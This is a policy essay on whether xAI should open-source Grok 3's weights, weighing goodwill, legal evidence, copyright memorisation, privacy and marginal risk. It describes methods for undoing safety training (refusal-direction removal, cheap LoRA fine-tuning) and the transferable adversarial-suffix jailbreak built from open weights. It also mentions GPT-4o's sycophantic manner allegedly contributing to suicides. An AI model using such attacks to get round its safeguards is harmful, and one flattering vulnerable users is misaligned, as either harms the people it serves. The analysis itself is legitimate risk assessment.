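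Another motive is goodwill, which in Musk's case is tied to his quarrel with OpenAI. He promised to open Grok-1 eleven days after he sued the company in February 2024. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* interpreted his later promise to open Grok 2 as a deliberate contrast with OpenAI, which kept GPT-4 closed. Malik (2025), in *Elon Musk Open-Sources Old Grok AI Model To Woo Developers*, saw the release as an attempt to win adoption among developers.

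But a company can get much of this goodwill without releasing weights. In July 2026, users discovered that Grok Build, xAI's programming tool, could upload their entire directories to the company's cloud storage. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, noted that xAI published the tool's code under Apache 2.0 the day after the backlash. That code runs on customers' own computers, and publishing it reveals nothing about the model behind it. Promises also bring goodwill before a company does any of the work, as the favourable coverage of Musk's one-word answer about Grok 3 shows.

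*Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* (Alomar, 2025) reports in general terms that supporters argue open releases promote transparency and help smaller companies and universities compete. The transparency argument is stronger for a former flagship than for most open models, because people relied on it and an outside group could investigate why it behaved as it did. The competition argument is weaker, because a small company that needs a good model can download a newer and better one from someone else.

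Attack of the Fanboy reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wants Washington to help American open models compete with Chinese ones, which some American firms already use because they are cheap and adaptable. This goal favours releasing models quickly, because a model released two months after launch can compete with DeepSeek's or Alibaba's latest, but one released after two years probably can't.

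Musk's promise on X to release Grok 3 creates no obvious legal duty to publish it, and he may have good reasons to change his mind. But broken promises hurt researchers who plan around them. A group that decided in late 2025 to wait for Grok 3 instead of studying Grok-2.5 would have lost a year by now.

### The case for keeping weights closed

Companies often say they need to protect methods still in use. In its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's size, architecture, data and training method, citing competition and safety. But a former flagship's weights reveal less than people expect. Outsiders know Grok-2.5's full dimensions but not what data xAI used or how it trained the model.

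A developer has more reason to keep an old flagship closed if it shares a pretrained base with the current one, as Grok 3 and Grok 4 may. Releasing the older model would then give competitors the product of the expensive pretraining run behind the newer one, and they could apply their own reinforcement learning to it without paying for that run. This would explain why xAI released Grok-2.5, which seems to have had no direct descendants, but has kept Grok 3 closed. xAI has not confirmed that Grok 3 and Grok 4 share a base, so this explanation is a guess.

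Altman stressed the risk of misuse in July 2025, when he postponed OpenAI's gpt-oss models for more safety tests and wrote that nobody can pull weights back once they are out. A company can block an abusive customer of its online service or add a filter, but it can do neither for a downloaded copy. Mistral faced this problem in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers leaked an older model. People kept sharing the files after Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak.

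Musk once accepted a version of this argument. At the trial, Savitt brought up an old email in which Musk replied "yup" to a comment that it would make sense to become less open as AI advanced. Musk could fairly answer that the comment was about the most advanced systems, and that he proposes to open only old ones.

Safety training does not remove the risk, because anyone who has the weights can undo it. The method of Arditi and colleagues removes a refusal direction without retraining, and cheap fine-tuning also works. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) describes fine-tuning the model for less than $200 on one GPU, after which it refused only about 1% of harmful requests in the paper's tests. At the rental price assumed earlier, $200 buys about eight hours on the eight GPUs that Grok-2.5 needs. Developers who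 publish a post-trained model should therefore assume that someone will make a version without refusals.

A more mundane obstacle is the staff time needed to support a release. Musk blamed the wait for Grok-2.5 on a team that had been busy with urgent problems. xAI may also have to write new loading code and instructions for Grok 3, since it has replaced much of its earlier software. But a release does not have to be polished. xAI published Grok-1 with a slow example program, and volunteers had the model running in better software within weeks. Publishing an old model might even save money, because the company can leave the serving to others. Anthropic has said that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in proportion to their number.

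### What published weights can prove in court

Weights can also serve as evidence. Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports that a lawyer asked Musk why he had used OpenAI's models in training xAI's, and he replied that using other AIs was "standard practice". If OpenAI wanted to show how much of Grok 3 came from OpenAI's models, it could use the weights to measure the exact probability that Grok 3 assigns to sentences ChatGPT wrote. However, OpenAI could already collect Grok 3's answers through the API, and nothing on record connects this dispute with the delay.

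Copyright holders would gain more. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues, in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that they would continue with the exact next 50:

P = p(t₁) × p(t₂) × … × p(t₅₀)

The probability P that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each correct next token. For P to exceed one half, those probabilities must average about 98.6%, which is very unlikely unless the model has memorised the passage. Llama 3.1 70B passed that threshold for about 42% of the first *Harry Potter* book. With only an API that returns text, a researcher would have to request each passage many times to estimate P, and a filter might block the answers.

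Releasing Grok's weights also raises a privacy problem, because xAI trains on posts from X. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which enforces European privacy law against X, opened an inquiry in April 2025 into the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok models. A regulator can order a company to retrain or withdraw a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. If Grok 3 contains personal data that xAI had no right to use, publishing the weights would make the violation permanent. A counterargument is that the posts were already public, and that xAI could test Grok 3 for memorised personal details before releasing it.

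### Is an old model safe because better ones exist?

The usual defence of opening a former flagship is that it adds no danger, since criminals can use something better. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) judges a release by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people can already do with existing models, web searches and other tools. On this view, a model's age doesn't matter in itself, and a two-year-old model could still be dangerous if nothing comparable is open.

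For an attacker, a stronger closed model is a poor substitute for an open one, because the company that runs it can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The risk of releasing a former flagship therefore has to be judged against models whose weights are public.

Grok 3 passes this test on the limited evidence available. xAI reported that it answered 84.6% of the GPQA science questions correctly with extended reasoning, about the same as Muse Glimmer and Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download and run on a single GPU. Larger open models, such as Kimi K3, are stronger still. Someone looking for scientific help with a weapon would therefore gain little from Grok 3, and would need much more hardware than Muse Glimmer or Gemma 4 31B requires. But GPQA is a general science exam, so it is only a rough guide to dangerous knowledge.

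OpenAI ran a more direct test before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), its researchers trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might. The resulting model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model and only slightly ahead of existing open models in biology. xAI could do the same with Grok 3 before releasing it, although that would take far more computing power than the GPQA comparison.

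Critics of judging releases by their marginal risk point out that if each developer may release a model slightly more dangerous than the last, the total danger grows even though each release looks harmless. This objection is weak against former flagships, because releasing a model that trails the best open ones doesn't raise the baseline for judging the next release.

The availability of better models does not prevent harms from an older model's release when those harms come from something other than capability. GPT-4o is the clearest example. Several families have sued OpenAI over the suicides of relatives, alleging that the model's agreeable manner contributed. The users who campaigned for GPT-4o wanted that manner and did not see newer models as a replacement, so a stronger model elsewhere would not have kept them from downloading GPT-4o if OpenAI had released it. The same applies to memorised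 personal data, because a better model from another company contains different data.

An old model's weights can also help people attack its successor. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues used the weights of Vicuna, an open model, to search for strings of odd-looking text that make a model comply with harmful requests. The search requires the weights because each step calculates which changes to the string would make a compliant answer more likely. They then tried the strings on closed models. The attack succeeded on more than 80% of requests to GPT-3.5 and about half of those to GPT-4, but only about 2% of those to Claude 2. The group suspected that the attack worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers.

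If training on a model's answers is enough to make attacks transfer from it, sharing its pretrained weights may well make them transfer better. Publishing Grok 3 could then make any current Grok built from the same pretrained weights easier to attack, even if many stronger open models exist. The risk would fall once xAI retired the last of those models. Before publishing, xAI could check this by building attack strings on Grok 3 and trying them on the models it still sells.
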